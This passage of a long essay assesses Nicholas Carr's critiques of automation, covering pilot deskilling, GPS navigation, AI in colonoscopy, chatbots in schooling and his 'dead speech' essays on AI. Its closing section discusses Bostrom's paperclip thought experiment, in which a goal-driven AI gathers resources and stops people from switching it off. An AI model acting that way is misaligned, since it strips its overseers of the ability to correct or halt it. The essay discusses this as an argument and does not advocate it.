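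The investigators named the captain's response as the probable cause. Plane & Pilot's *Analyzing Pilot Performance* lists their four contributing factors: the crew failed to notice their falling airspeed, they broke the rule against idle conversation at critical stages of a flight, the captain managed the flight poorly, and Colgan had inadequate procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions. The unnoticed airspeed fits Carr's account of complacency well. Deskilling is harder to find in these conclusions. The investigators wrote of "startle and confusion" and called the captain's reaction inconsistent with his training, but this doesn't show whether he had lost a skill through disuse or had simply panicked.

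Air France 447 is the better example. On the night of 31 May, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris, and over the Atlantic ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The readings no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error. The captain had left two co-pilots at the controls. One of them kept pulling back on the stick after the stall warning sounded, and even after the sensors had recovered. The plane fell 35,000 feet in about three minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

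The French investigators cited the faulty readings and the pilots' "inappropriate control inputs", according to AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). They concluded that the co-pilots never understood that the plane was stalling. One of their earlier reports had found that the two had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012). Flying magazine quoted the final report as describing the crew's "total loss of cognitive control of the situation".

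Here a rare failure caught the crew unprepared, much as Bainbridge had predicted. The co-pilots can't have lost a skill that nobody had taught them, but the definition of deskilling also covers abilities that people never acquire because a machine does the work. That probably applies here, since autopilots normally fly the plane at that height. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

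Flying has nevertheless become much safer, and Carr agreed that autopilots had helped. In *The View from the Glass Cage*, a review of the book for Christianity Today, Alan Jacobs accepted that complacency, bias and rusty skills had caused deaths, but thought that flying without automation would almost certainly cause more. If better autopilots cut the number of emergencies by 90 percent but made crews twice as likely to mishandle each one, accidents would still fall by 80 percent.

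The reviewers in The New Atlantis replied that this objection misses Carr's point, which was about the altered relation between the pilot and the plane. But that reply doesn't address safety. A better one is that Carr wanted pilots to keep practising alongside the autopilot and never proposed removing it. The relevant comparison is therefore between automation with practice and automation without it, which the overall safety record can't settle.

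Kevin Kelly of *Wired* wrote that humans should not be flying planes in the long run, and the investor Vinod Khosla expected software eventually to replace primary-care doctors. Carr answered that no machine is infallible, that complicated systems have more ways to fail, and that even a perfect machine would have to work in an imperfect world. This is true, but it doesn't show that a human backup would do better. If a machine makes fewer serious mistakes alone than with a bored supervisor, then judging by outcomes, it is better to remove the supervisor.

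### Skill and effort

Carr's other argument is that automation makes its users less able and less engaged, because skill comes from effort and automation removes the effort. This argument would still apply if no plane ever crashed.

Carr was arguing against the idea, expressed by the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead in 1911, that civilization advances by increasing the number of important things people can do without thinking about them. On this view, mental effort is scarce, so a machine that saves some of it should leave more for higher pursuits. In a second essay, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Danaher pointed out that this argument also assumes that people will spend the saved effort on something harder and that machines will take over only trivial work. Carr doubted both assumptions. He thought software was already taking over analysis and judgement,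 and often left its users to enter data and watch for errors.

His argument draws on the generation effect, which psychologists have studied since the late 1970s. People remember information better when they produce it themselves. Someone who sees "hot: c___" and has to supply "cold" will later recall the pair better than someone who only reads "hot: cold". Later experiments found similar benefits for understanding and problem solving.

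Christof van Nimwegen, a Dutch cognitive psychologist, tested something close to this with software. He asked two groups to solve a version of the logic puzzle Missionaries and Cannibals. Players had to move five yellow balls (the missionaries) and five blue ones (the cannibals) across a river in a boat that held three. The blue balls could never outnumber any yellow ones with them, in the boat or on either bank. One group's software highlighted the legal moves, while the other's gave no help.

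The group with help was faster at first, but as the test went on, the unaided players planned better and made fewer mistakes. When Van Nimwegen brought both groups back eight months later, those who had worked without help finished almost twice as quickly.

The experiment is good evidence that help can stop people from learning. It is weaker evidence about whether experts lose what they already know, since nobody in it began as an expert. It also doesn't test Whitehead's idea, because the players with the helpful software were still doing the puzzle and had nothing more important to do with the effort they saved.

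Carr's evidence from real workplaces was weaker. Australian researchers tested accountants at three international firms. At two, software recommended which business risks to include in a client's audit file, while at the third the accountants chose the risks from a list themselves. Those at the third firm understood the different forms of risk significantly better. But the study covered only three firms, so the difference might come from whom each firm hired or how it trained them.

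Carr wrote with most feeling about the Inuit hunters of Igloolik, an island in northern Canada. For some 4,000 years they had found their way across ice and tundra by reading winds, snowdrifts, stars, tides and the behaviour of animals. Younger hunters then began to use GPS. Reports of serious accidents spread, because a receiver can fail and a route that looks direct on a satellite map may cross thin ice. Claudio Aporta, an anthropologist at Carleton University who had studied the hunters for more than 15 years, said that their way-finding skills and feel for the land had weakened, and described a hunter who follows GPS as travelling "blindfolded".

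Both of Carr's arguments apply to this hunter. He may die if his receiver breaks, and even if it never does, he knows less about the place where he lives. Carr cared more about this loss of knowledge. He thought people come to understand the world by working in it, and that automation turns them "from actors into observers". He also drew on the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who found that people are often happier when absorbed in demanding work than in their free time, even though they look forward to free time.

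Danaher's main objection was that automation is too varied for such a general verdict. A machine may gather information, process it, act on it or learn from the results, and people can keep or share any of these roles. An ordinary car does the moving while the driver watches the road and makes the decisions. Adding GPS hands over the choice of route but not the steering. There is no reason to expect the same losses in each case. Danaher also complained that many of Carr's stories had no comparison group. To judge automated navigation by the grounding of the *Royal Majesty*, for example, we would also need to know how many groundings it has prevented.

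Danaher was more sympathetic to Carr's argument about people, and said that the studies he looked up matched Carr's descriptions. But the loss of skill may be limited to the task that the machine takes over, and Carr had no direct evidence that it spreads further. Somebody who gets worse at a river-crossing puzzle has not become worse at thinking, and the loss matters only if the puzzle does. Danaher also noticed a paradox. Learning to drive mostly means making deliberate actions automatic, so why is it better to automate a task inside one's head than outside it? A partial answer is that a driver's habits still work when an external device has no power. Carr's case is strongest for skills that people value for themselves or will need in an emergency.

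### Keeping people in practice

Carr's remedy was to design automation so that its users keep practising. Software could hand control back to the operator at frequent but irregular intervals, because someone who knows she may have to take over at any moment has a reason to keep paying attention. Designers could also leave some of the challenging work to people, or build in exercises that make users repeat difficult tasks. His small example of good design was the early spell checker, which pointed out a mistake and so gave the writer a spelling lesson. Autocorrect teaches nothing because it fixes the mistake before the writer has noticed it.

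Carr admitted that all this takes time. "Learning requires inefficiency," he wrote. He expected that businesses would rarely accept that inefficiency and that most individuals would choose the easier program.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, thought this admission undermined the remedy. In *The Taming of Tech Criticism* (Morozov, 2015), an essay for *The Baffler*, he argued that Carr could not believe that profit drives technology companies and still hope they would make their products more demanding. In Morozov's view, either Carr knew the plan would fail, or he believed consumers would give up convenience and ask for such products.

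Morozov's larger complaint was that Carr moralised, treating people's reliance on automation as laziness or confusion when many of them have no time to do things any other way. Cooking elaborate meals and looking after one's own children without apps are much easier for people who are rich and don't have to work. Morozov also thought that Carr took existing arrangements for granted. Carr compared driving a car with sitting in a self-driving one and left out public transport, although nobody supposes that good metro systems make passengers deskilled and unhappy. When Carr regretted that automated trading was eroding financial professionals' skills, Morozov asked, "How is this not good news?"

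In *Evgeny Morozov has a litmus test for technology critics*, published on Rough Type, Carr replied that Morozov would accept only criticism that shared Morozov's radical politics. Carr defended a tradition that begins with how tools shape people's experience, and said that Morozov had ignored the book's discussion of the politics of progress. Carr was right that one can study what GPS does to a driver without a theory of capitalism, but he didn't answer the point about necessity.

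Carr made that point look harder to answer than it is. A parent who relies on an app because she has no time loses practice just as a lazy one does, so economic pressure changes who is to blame but doesn't reduce the loss. Carr's best cases also involve little consumer choice. Airlines decide how much their pilots use the autopilot, and a regulator can require practice that no airline would pay for on its own. Morozov's criticism of the remedy holds for phones and household gadgets, because regulators are unlikely to insist on products that are harder to use.

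### Drivers and colonoscopists

Studies of GPS published since the book give Carr some support. In 2017 Amir-Homayoun Javadi, Hugo Spiers and colleagues at University College London scanned 24 people as they navigated a simulation of London's Soho. Activity in the hippocampus, the region enlarged in taxi drivers, rose as participants entered new streets when they were working out their own route, but not when they were following instructions. People who follow directions therefore seem to skip the mental work, although the scans can't show that they lose any ability as a result.

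Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot of McGill University looked for such a loss in 2020. Among 50 regular drivers, those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. People with a poor sense of direction might use GPS more, so Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most since the first test. Carr would expect decline to follow GPS use, but the follow-up was very small, and the researchers did not assign people to use or avoid GPS.

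The stakes are higher in medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey of American health-care workers in which 77 percent of physicians worried that they would lose their skills by relying too much on AI. The best-known evidence that this can happen comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

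Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The doctors then worked with the AI on some days and without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

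Before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. This drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. With AI, the rate was 25.3 percent, no significant improvement on the rate before AI arrived.

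The study was observational, and other things changed besides the use of AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier or more tired doctors might have missed more. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, which could partly be chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average. The doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

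Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. That doubt seems right, so "deskilling" may be the wrong word even if AI did cause the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. In Carr's terms, that is closer to complacency that persists when doctors work without AI.

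A Norwegian trial fits this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least five millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3 percent before, 26.7 percent during and 27.2 percent after, with no significant change. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they had AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

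The trial doesn't clearly refute the Polish study. The less experienced doctors did their last examinations an average of about two years after they began, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Probably the most important difference, which Pedersen and colleagues point out, is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. But a hospital that buys such a system usually means to keep it, and its doctors would then work unaided mainly when the system breaks down. Neither study tested doctors in that situation, which is the one Bainbridge was worried about.

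## Superbloom, New Cartographies and Carr's views on AI

Carr told Akash Kapur in *How Technologies Divide Us* (2025) that his last three books share a theme. Each looks at what happens when people apply industrial goals, such as efficiency and speed, to something personal. *The Shallows* covers thinking, *The Glass Cage* covers doing, and *Superbloom: How Technologies of Connection Tear Us Apart* (2025) covers communicating.

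The title of *Superbloom* refers to the spring of 2019, when orange poppies covered Walker Canyon in southern California after a wet winter. An influencer posted pictures of herself among them, the hashtag #superbloom spread, and crowds clogged the roads and trampled the flowers. Carr thinks people now live in a permanent superbloom of messages. On Rough Type, he credited the book's central paradox to the Canadian scholar Harold Innis, who said in a 1947 lecture that "enormous improvements in communication have made understanding more difficult".

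### Why more messages might mean less understanding

Carr gave several reasons why this might be true. People can't weigh everything they hear, so they rely on stereotypes and whatever they hear most often, and more information doesn't change that. They also learn more about one another, including things they dislike. Carr cited a 1976 study in which psychologists interviewed the residents of about 200 condominiums in southern California. Next-door neighbours were likely to be close friends, but also far more likely to be enemies. Adam Joinson, a British psychologist, calls the online equivalent "digital crowding". Fast communication makes things worse because it gives people less time to calm down than writing a letter does. In the summer of 1914, diplomats used telegraphs and telephones mostly to threaten one another.

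These examples prove less than Carr wanted. People in condominiums share walls and parking spaces, so they can't avoid an annoying neighbor as easily as someone on social media can mute a stranger. Slow messages can also be dangerous. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to get through, and the two governments were worried enough to set up a direct link the following year.

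The book also traces how machines took over communication, which involves creating a message, selecting it for an audience and transmitting it. For well over a century, from the telegraph to television, machines only transmitted messages. In 2006 Facebook introduced its News Feed, and software began to choose what each user saw. The blogger Jim Nielsen, who keeps public notes on Carr's writing, quotes Carr as saying that society was "neither prepared for nor capable of addressing" this change. ChatGPT, released in 2022, then let machines create messages as well.

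Carr also regretted the loss of boundaries between media. A newspaper, a record player and a telephone each did one thing, so people had to decide what they wanted to do. In the 1990s these media merged into one network. Congress could have regulated that network as it had regulated radio. According to The Hedgehog Review's *Taking Tech to Task*, Carr argued that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 instead erased the distinction between private correspondence and broadcasting. He calls the result "content collapse", because everything now competes for attention in the same stream.

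In *The Case for Kicking the Stone* (2025), a favourable review, the science writer Philip Ball accepted Carr's argument that digital media differ from the print and television that alarmed earlier critics. The older media took some effort to use, which left room for reflection. But Ball thought Carr sometimes went beyond the evidence, for example by accepting the contested claims that false stories spread faster than true ones and that social media causes depression in young people. He also asked whether communication technology had not relieved people's isolation during the pandemic.

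Sam Kean was harder on the book in *All Talk*, his review in The American Scholar. He called its chapters "a hodgepodge" and mocked Carr's claim that texting abbreviations marginalize contemplative thought. "But can we really pin all this on a few lols?" he asked. Kean is right that the abbreviations are too trivial to cause such a large effect. He preferred the book's history, particularly its account of repeated predictions that the telegraph, radio and then the internet would bring harmony.

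The remedy that interested Carr most was to add friction to social media, by banning infinite scrolling or charging a small fee to repost a message. He doubted that it would work, because people had already built their lives around frictionless social media. *Who can save us from social media?* (Carr, 2025), an excerpt in the Harvard Gazette, suggests that it may be too late for regulation, which leaves individuals to change their own habits. This is a weaker remedy than the one in *The Glass Cage*, where an airline or a regulator could act for everybody, because someone who gives up social media still has to live with the politics it helps produce.

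Carr has since paid more attention to political power. *Operation Gaslight* (Carr, 2026) reviews Jacob Siegel's *The Information State*, a history of how American governments have used communication systems to watch citizens and influence their opinions since Woodrow Wilson set up a propaganda committee in 1917. In a July 2026 interview, John Patrick Pullen's *The algorithm isn't going to serve you this Nicholas Carr interview*, Carr said that technology leaders used to think politics was beneath them but saw Donald Trump's second campaign as an opportunity to gain power.

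### New Cartographies and dead speech

Carr's first post on New Cartographies, "Dead Labor, Dead Speech" (2024), began what became a series on AI called Dead Speech.

The posts are mostly about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Its developers train it on an enormous amount of text. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and the training process adjusts the numbers to make the correct prediction more likely. To write something, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text and predicts the next. Developers later train the model on people's ratings of its answers, and on mathematics and programming problems where a computer can check the result. Carr's descriptions of AI fit the training on human text much better than the training on problems.

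Karl Marx called capital dead labour because machines embody the work of the people who built them. Carr argued similarly that AI companies use living speech, in the form of people's writing, art and music, as raw material for language models, whose output is "dead speech". He wrote that models feed "vampire-like" on human culture and would fall silent without it.

He also thought that this speech affects the people who use it. In a passage Nielsen quotes in *We're All Content Creators for Machines*, Carr wrote that a model is good at summary and mimicry but can handle only meanings that can be spelled out, and that people who let it speak for them start to want such "naked information" themselves. Carr had ended his 2008 *Atlantic* essay with much the same fear, that human intelligence would flatten into artificial intelligence.

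In a January 2026 essay for the online magazine UnHerd, Carr (2026) compared AI with T. S. Eliot's account of how poets work. Eliot thought that a poet absorbs the literature of the past until it becomes instinctive, then turns it into something new through his own sensibility. Carr called generative AI a parody of this process, with a statistical model in place of literary tradition and a prediction function in place of the poet's talent.

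Carr is right that the models began with human expression, but drawing on earlier writing can't be what makes speech dead, because Eliot's *The Waste Land* is also full of other people's lines. Carr's better argument is that chatbots have no personality or emotions, so nobody is speaking. This matters a great deal in a condolence letter and hardly at all in dishwasher instructions, which suggests that "dead" is a reasonable complaint about some uses of AI but not others.

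Marx's ideas can also support a more hopeful view of the technology. Nieto, in *Large Language Models, and the Humanization of Nature through Artificial Communication*, agrees with Carr that large language models process information without understanding it. But Nieto sees them as a realisation of people's ability to communicate, which becomes alienating under capitalism. On this reading, the problem is more the economic system around the models than the kind of speech they produce.

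Carr's economic argument is stronger than his metaphor. In a post about Spotify, he wrote that platforms always look for the cheapest content that will hold an audience, and that AI will let them generate it on demand, with less need for artists. He told Pullen that people who get used to AI summaries may lose the ability to engage with the originals, and that writers and musicians will then have less reason to produce them. He made a similar argument about Wikipedia and professional encyclopedias in 2005. AI companies can rely somewhat less on human writers by training models on problems with checkable answers, but that doesn't help with journalism, because a computer can't check what happened at a council meeting unless somebody attended it.

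In a 2026 post in the series, Carr argued that AI also harms writers who never use it, since readers now wonder whether a person wrote their books. That seems true. He also wrote that anyone who uses AI to write or code something will always know they are a fraud, which is much harder to believe. Programmers have relied on software to write their machine code for decades, and they don't seem to feel like frauds.

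### Students who skip the work

Carr's most testable claim about AI concerns education. In "The Myth of Automated Learning", a 2025 post that Nielsen (2025) excerpted, he argued that people worry too much about cheating and too little about learning. A teacher assigns an essay on *Hamlet* to find out whether the student has read the sources, worked out an argument and expressed it clearly, and the student can throw the essay away once it is marked. AI lets students produce the essay without doing this work, so the essay no longer shows whether they have done it, and they learn nothing. Carr wrote that a B student with AI "can produce A work while turning into a C student".

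This is the deskilling argument from *The Glass Cage*, and it again relies on the generation effect. Carr's evidence in the post included a comment from a student who could not go ten seconds without ChatGPT and knew they were learning nothing. Carr has defended this sort of evidence, telling Pullen that the journalistic norm of preferring surveys and experiments to anecdotes is "really wrongheaded". But one student's comment can't show how common the problem is, or whether AI caused it.

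Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a much better test, published in *PNAS* as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised mathematics. Some had only their notes and textbooks, some also had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and the rest had a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and was told not to reveal the answer. The pupils then sat an exam without help.

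| Help during practice | Practice score compared with no AI | Exam score compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48 percent higher | 17 percent lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127 percent higher | No significant difference |

Pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did better work but learned less, and they didn't notice, which is almost exactly what Carr predicted. The chatbot solved the problems correctly only about half the time, so a current model might have different effects. It would make fewer mistakes, but pupils would have even less reason to work through its answers.

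The hints are the best objection to Carr, because they removed most of the harm. But they produced no measurable gain on the exam, even though students did far better in practice. Other tutors have done better. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard reported in 2025 that physics students learned more than twice as much from a specially designed AI tutor as from an active-learning class, and in less time. The students were tested right after each lesson, so the trial didn't measure how much they remembered later. Microsoft (2025), which sells AI to schools, found in a review of the wider research that general chatbots without teaching guardrails can harm critical thinking, while purpose-built tutors show promise.

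Adults can lose out in the same way. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before. Programmers with an AI assistant scored 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, against 67 percent for those without one. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about debugging, probably because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

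However, AI users who asked for explanations, or who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves, did well, averaging 65 percent or more. Those who had the assistant do the work averaged less than 40 percent. These subgroups were very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so perhaps the more curious ones would have learned more anyway. Still, the pattern fits what Carr wrote about writing assignments, that students learn by doing the work.

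Some evidence suggests that AI has also weakened grades as a proxy. Futurism reported on a University of California, Berkeley study that found the share of A grades in courses vulnerable to AI cheating had risen by about 30 percent since ChatGPT came out. The study distinguishes between AI that supports students' work and AI that replaces it. But grades alone don't fully support Gizmodo's headline, *Students Are Learning Less and Getting Higher Grades Because of AI*. Higher grades are evidence for the first half of Carr's line about the B student, but only tests taken without AI can settle the second half.

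Carr's argument therefore holds up well for students who hand their work to a general chatbot, which is what he was writing about, but it doesn't show that software can't teach. His title suggests that automated learning is a myth, which is a stronger claim than his argument needs.

### What "AGI" leaves out

AI companies often say their goal is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means a system that can match people across most intellectual tasks. In "Against Compression", another 2025 post, Carr proposed that AGI really stands for "artificial generalizing intelligence". Generalising means finding a pattern in many cases and deriving a rule from it, which is a kind of compression because the rule takes up less room than the cases it covers. Carr accepted that machines can generalise, but he thought this left out everything that frees people from rules and patterns, including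 imagination, metaphor, critical thinking, contemplation and the perception of beauty. In a passage that appears in Nielsen's notes on *Against Compression* (2025), he accused AI developers of reducing intelligence to what their machines can do and then calling the machines intelligent.

A year later, that list looks less secure. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Mathematicians had tried for generations to find out whether this was possible. If generalising is enough to solve this problem, it includes much of what people normally mean by imagination and critical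 thinking.

Carr could reply that some of the imagination may have been human. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Carr could also reply that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check a proof and nobody can check a poem in the same way. Both replies have some force, but they retreat from his original claim that critical thinking lay outside what these systems do. A system has to tell good arguments from bad ones to get through a proof like this.

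The proof is not evidence about contemplation or the perception of beauty. If Carr means that a model has no inner experience of these things, solving even very hard problems can't refute him. But then he is no longer talking about intelligence as most people use the word, and he risks changing the definition to get the answer he wants, as he accused the developers of doing.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, suggest a better way to put Carr's point. They expect AI to be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, in combinations not seen in people, and they reject the idea that it is moving along a single line towards human intelligence and then past it. Their view supports Carr's suspicion of "general" as a label, but not his view that the machines aren't really intelligent.

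In "Against Compression", Carr also worries that the companies that own the computers will control AI systems, because developers solved automated abstraction with huge amounts of data and computing power. He wrote that Mark Zuckerberg came to set the terms for how people socialise, and that the designers of AI seem likely to set the terms for how people think. This worry doesn't depend on any definition, and more capable models make it more serious.

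### The paperclip as a fable

When people first asked Carr whether AI might destroy humanity, he dismissed the idea. In a 2014 blog post, when *The Glass Cage* was new, he wrote that the idea of AI as the greatest existential threat left him "yawning". He saw only an "exquisitely small" chance that computers would decide to take over the world, hatch a "nefarious plan" and carry it out. He thought people should worry about war and plague instead.

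The New Atlantis published a reply with two objections. The first was that Carr seemed to limit his scepticism to the near future, although work done today might lay the foundations for a later danger. The second was that, while nobody is in favour of plague, some people were trying to build conscious machines and welcomed the prospect that these would replace humanity. Carr answered in the comments that he was happy to extend his scepticism to the far future. He agreed that the second point was worrying, but he was more concerned about the rise of such a "misanthropic attitude" than about the machines.

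He sounded less certain by 2025, when he told Kapur that "no one knows how AI is going to play out" and compared the moment to the internet boom of the late 1990s. The same year, in "Strong Men and Strong Machines", he quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warning that machines will do what people ask "and not what we ought to ask them to do".

Wiener's warning is close to the point of the best-known story about AI risk, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligent AI that is given the goal of making paperclips and turns everything it can reach into them, including people. In "Is AI the Paperclip?", a post from February 2026, Carr argued that the story is more compelling as a fable about people. He asked whether people were not "madly harvesting the world's resources" to improve AI (quoted in Nielsen, 2026). Elon Musk had just announced that he was merging his AI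 company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX, and described space-based AI as the only way to scale. Carr took this as a sign that the people building AI would not stop at the Earth's resources.

Carr also suggested that all this effort was bringing diminishing returns. Whether he is right depends on the measure, but there is no sign of a slowdown in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single scale. Epoch AI, the research group that produces the index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above the previous record.

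The costs have risen much faster. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most advanced models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If each year's 14-point gain takes more than twice the resources of the last, returns per dollar are falling even though progress is steady. But points on the index don't measure usefulness, and the next five may be worth far more to a company or a scientist than the last five.

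The fable works quite well as a description of the AI industry, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, which was about machines. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible would have a reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because both would lead to more paperclips. It would not need to be conscious or hate anybody, and greater intelligence would not by itself give it a better goal. Bostrom's argument never included the "nefarious plan" that made Carr yawn in 2014, and in 2026 Carr changed the subject instead of rebutting it.

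The two readings are also compatible. If the people building AI are as single-minded as Carr thinks, they are less likely to slow down and check their systems' goals, which makes Bostrom's version of the story more likely to come true.
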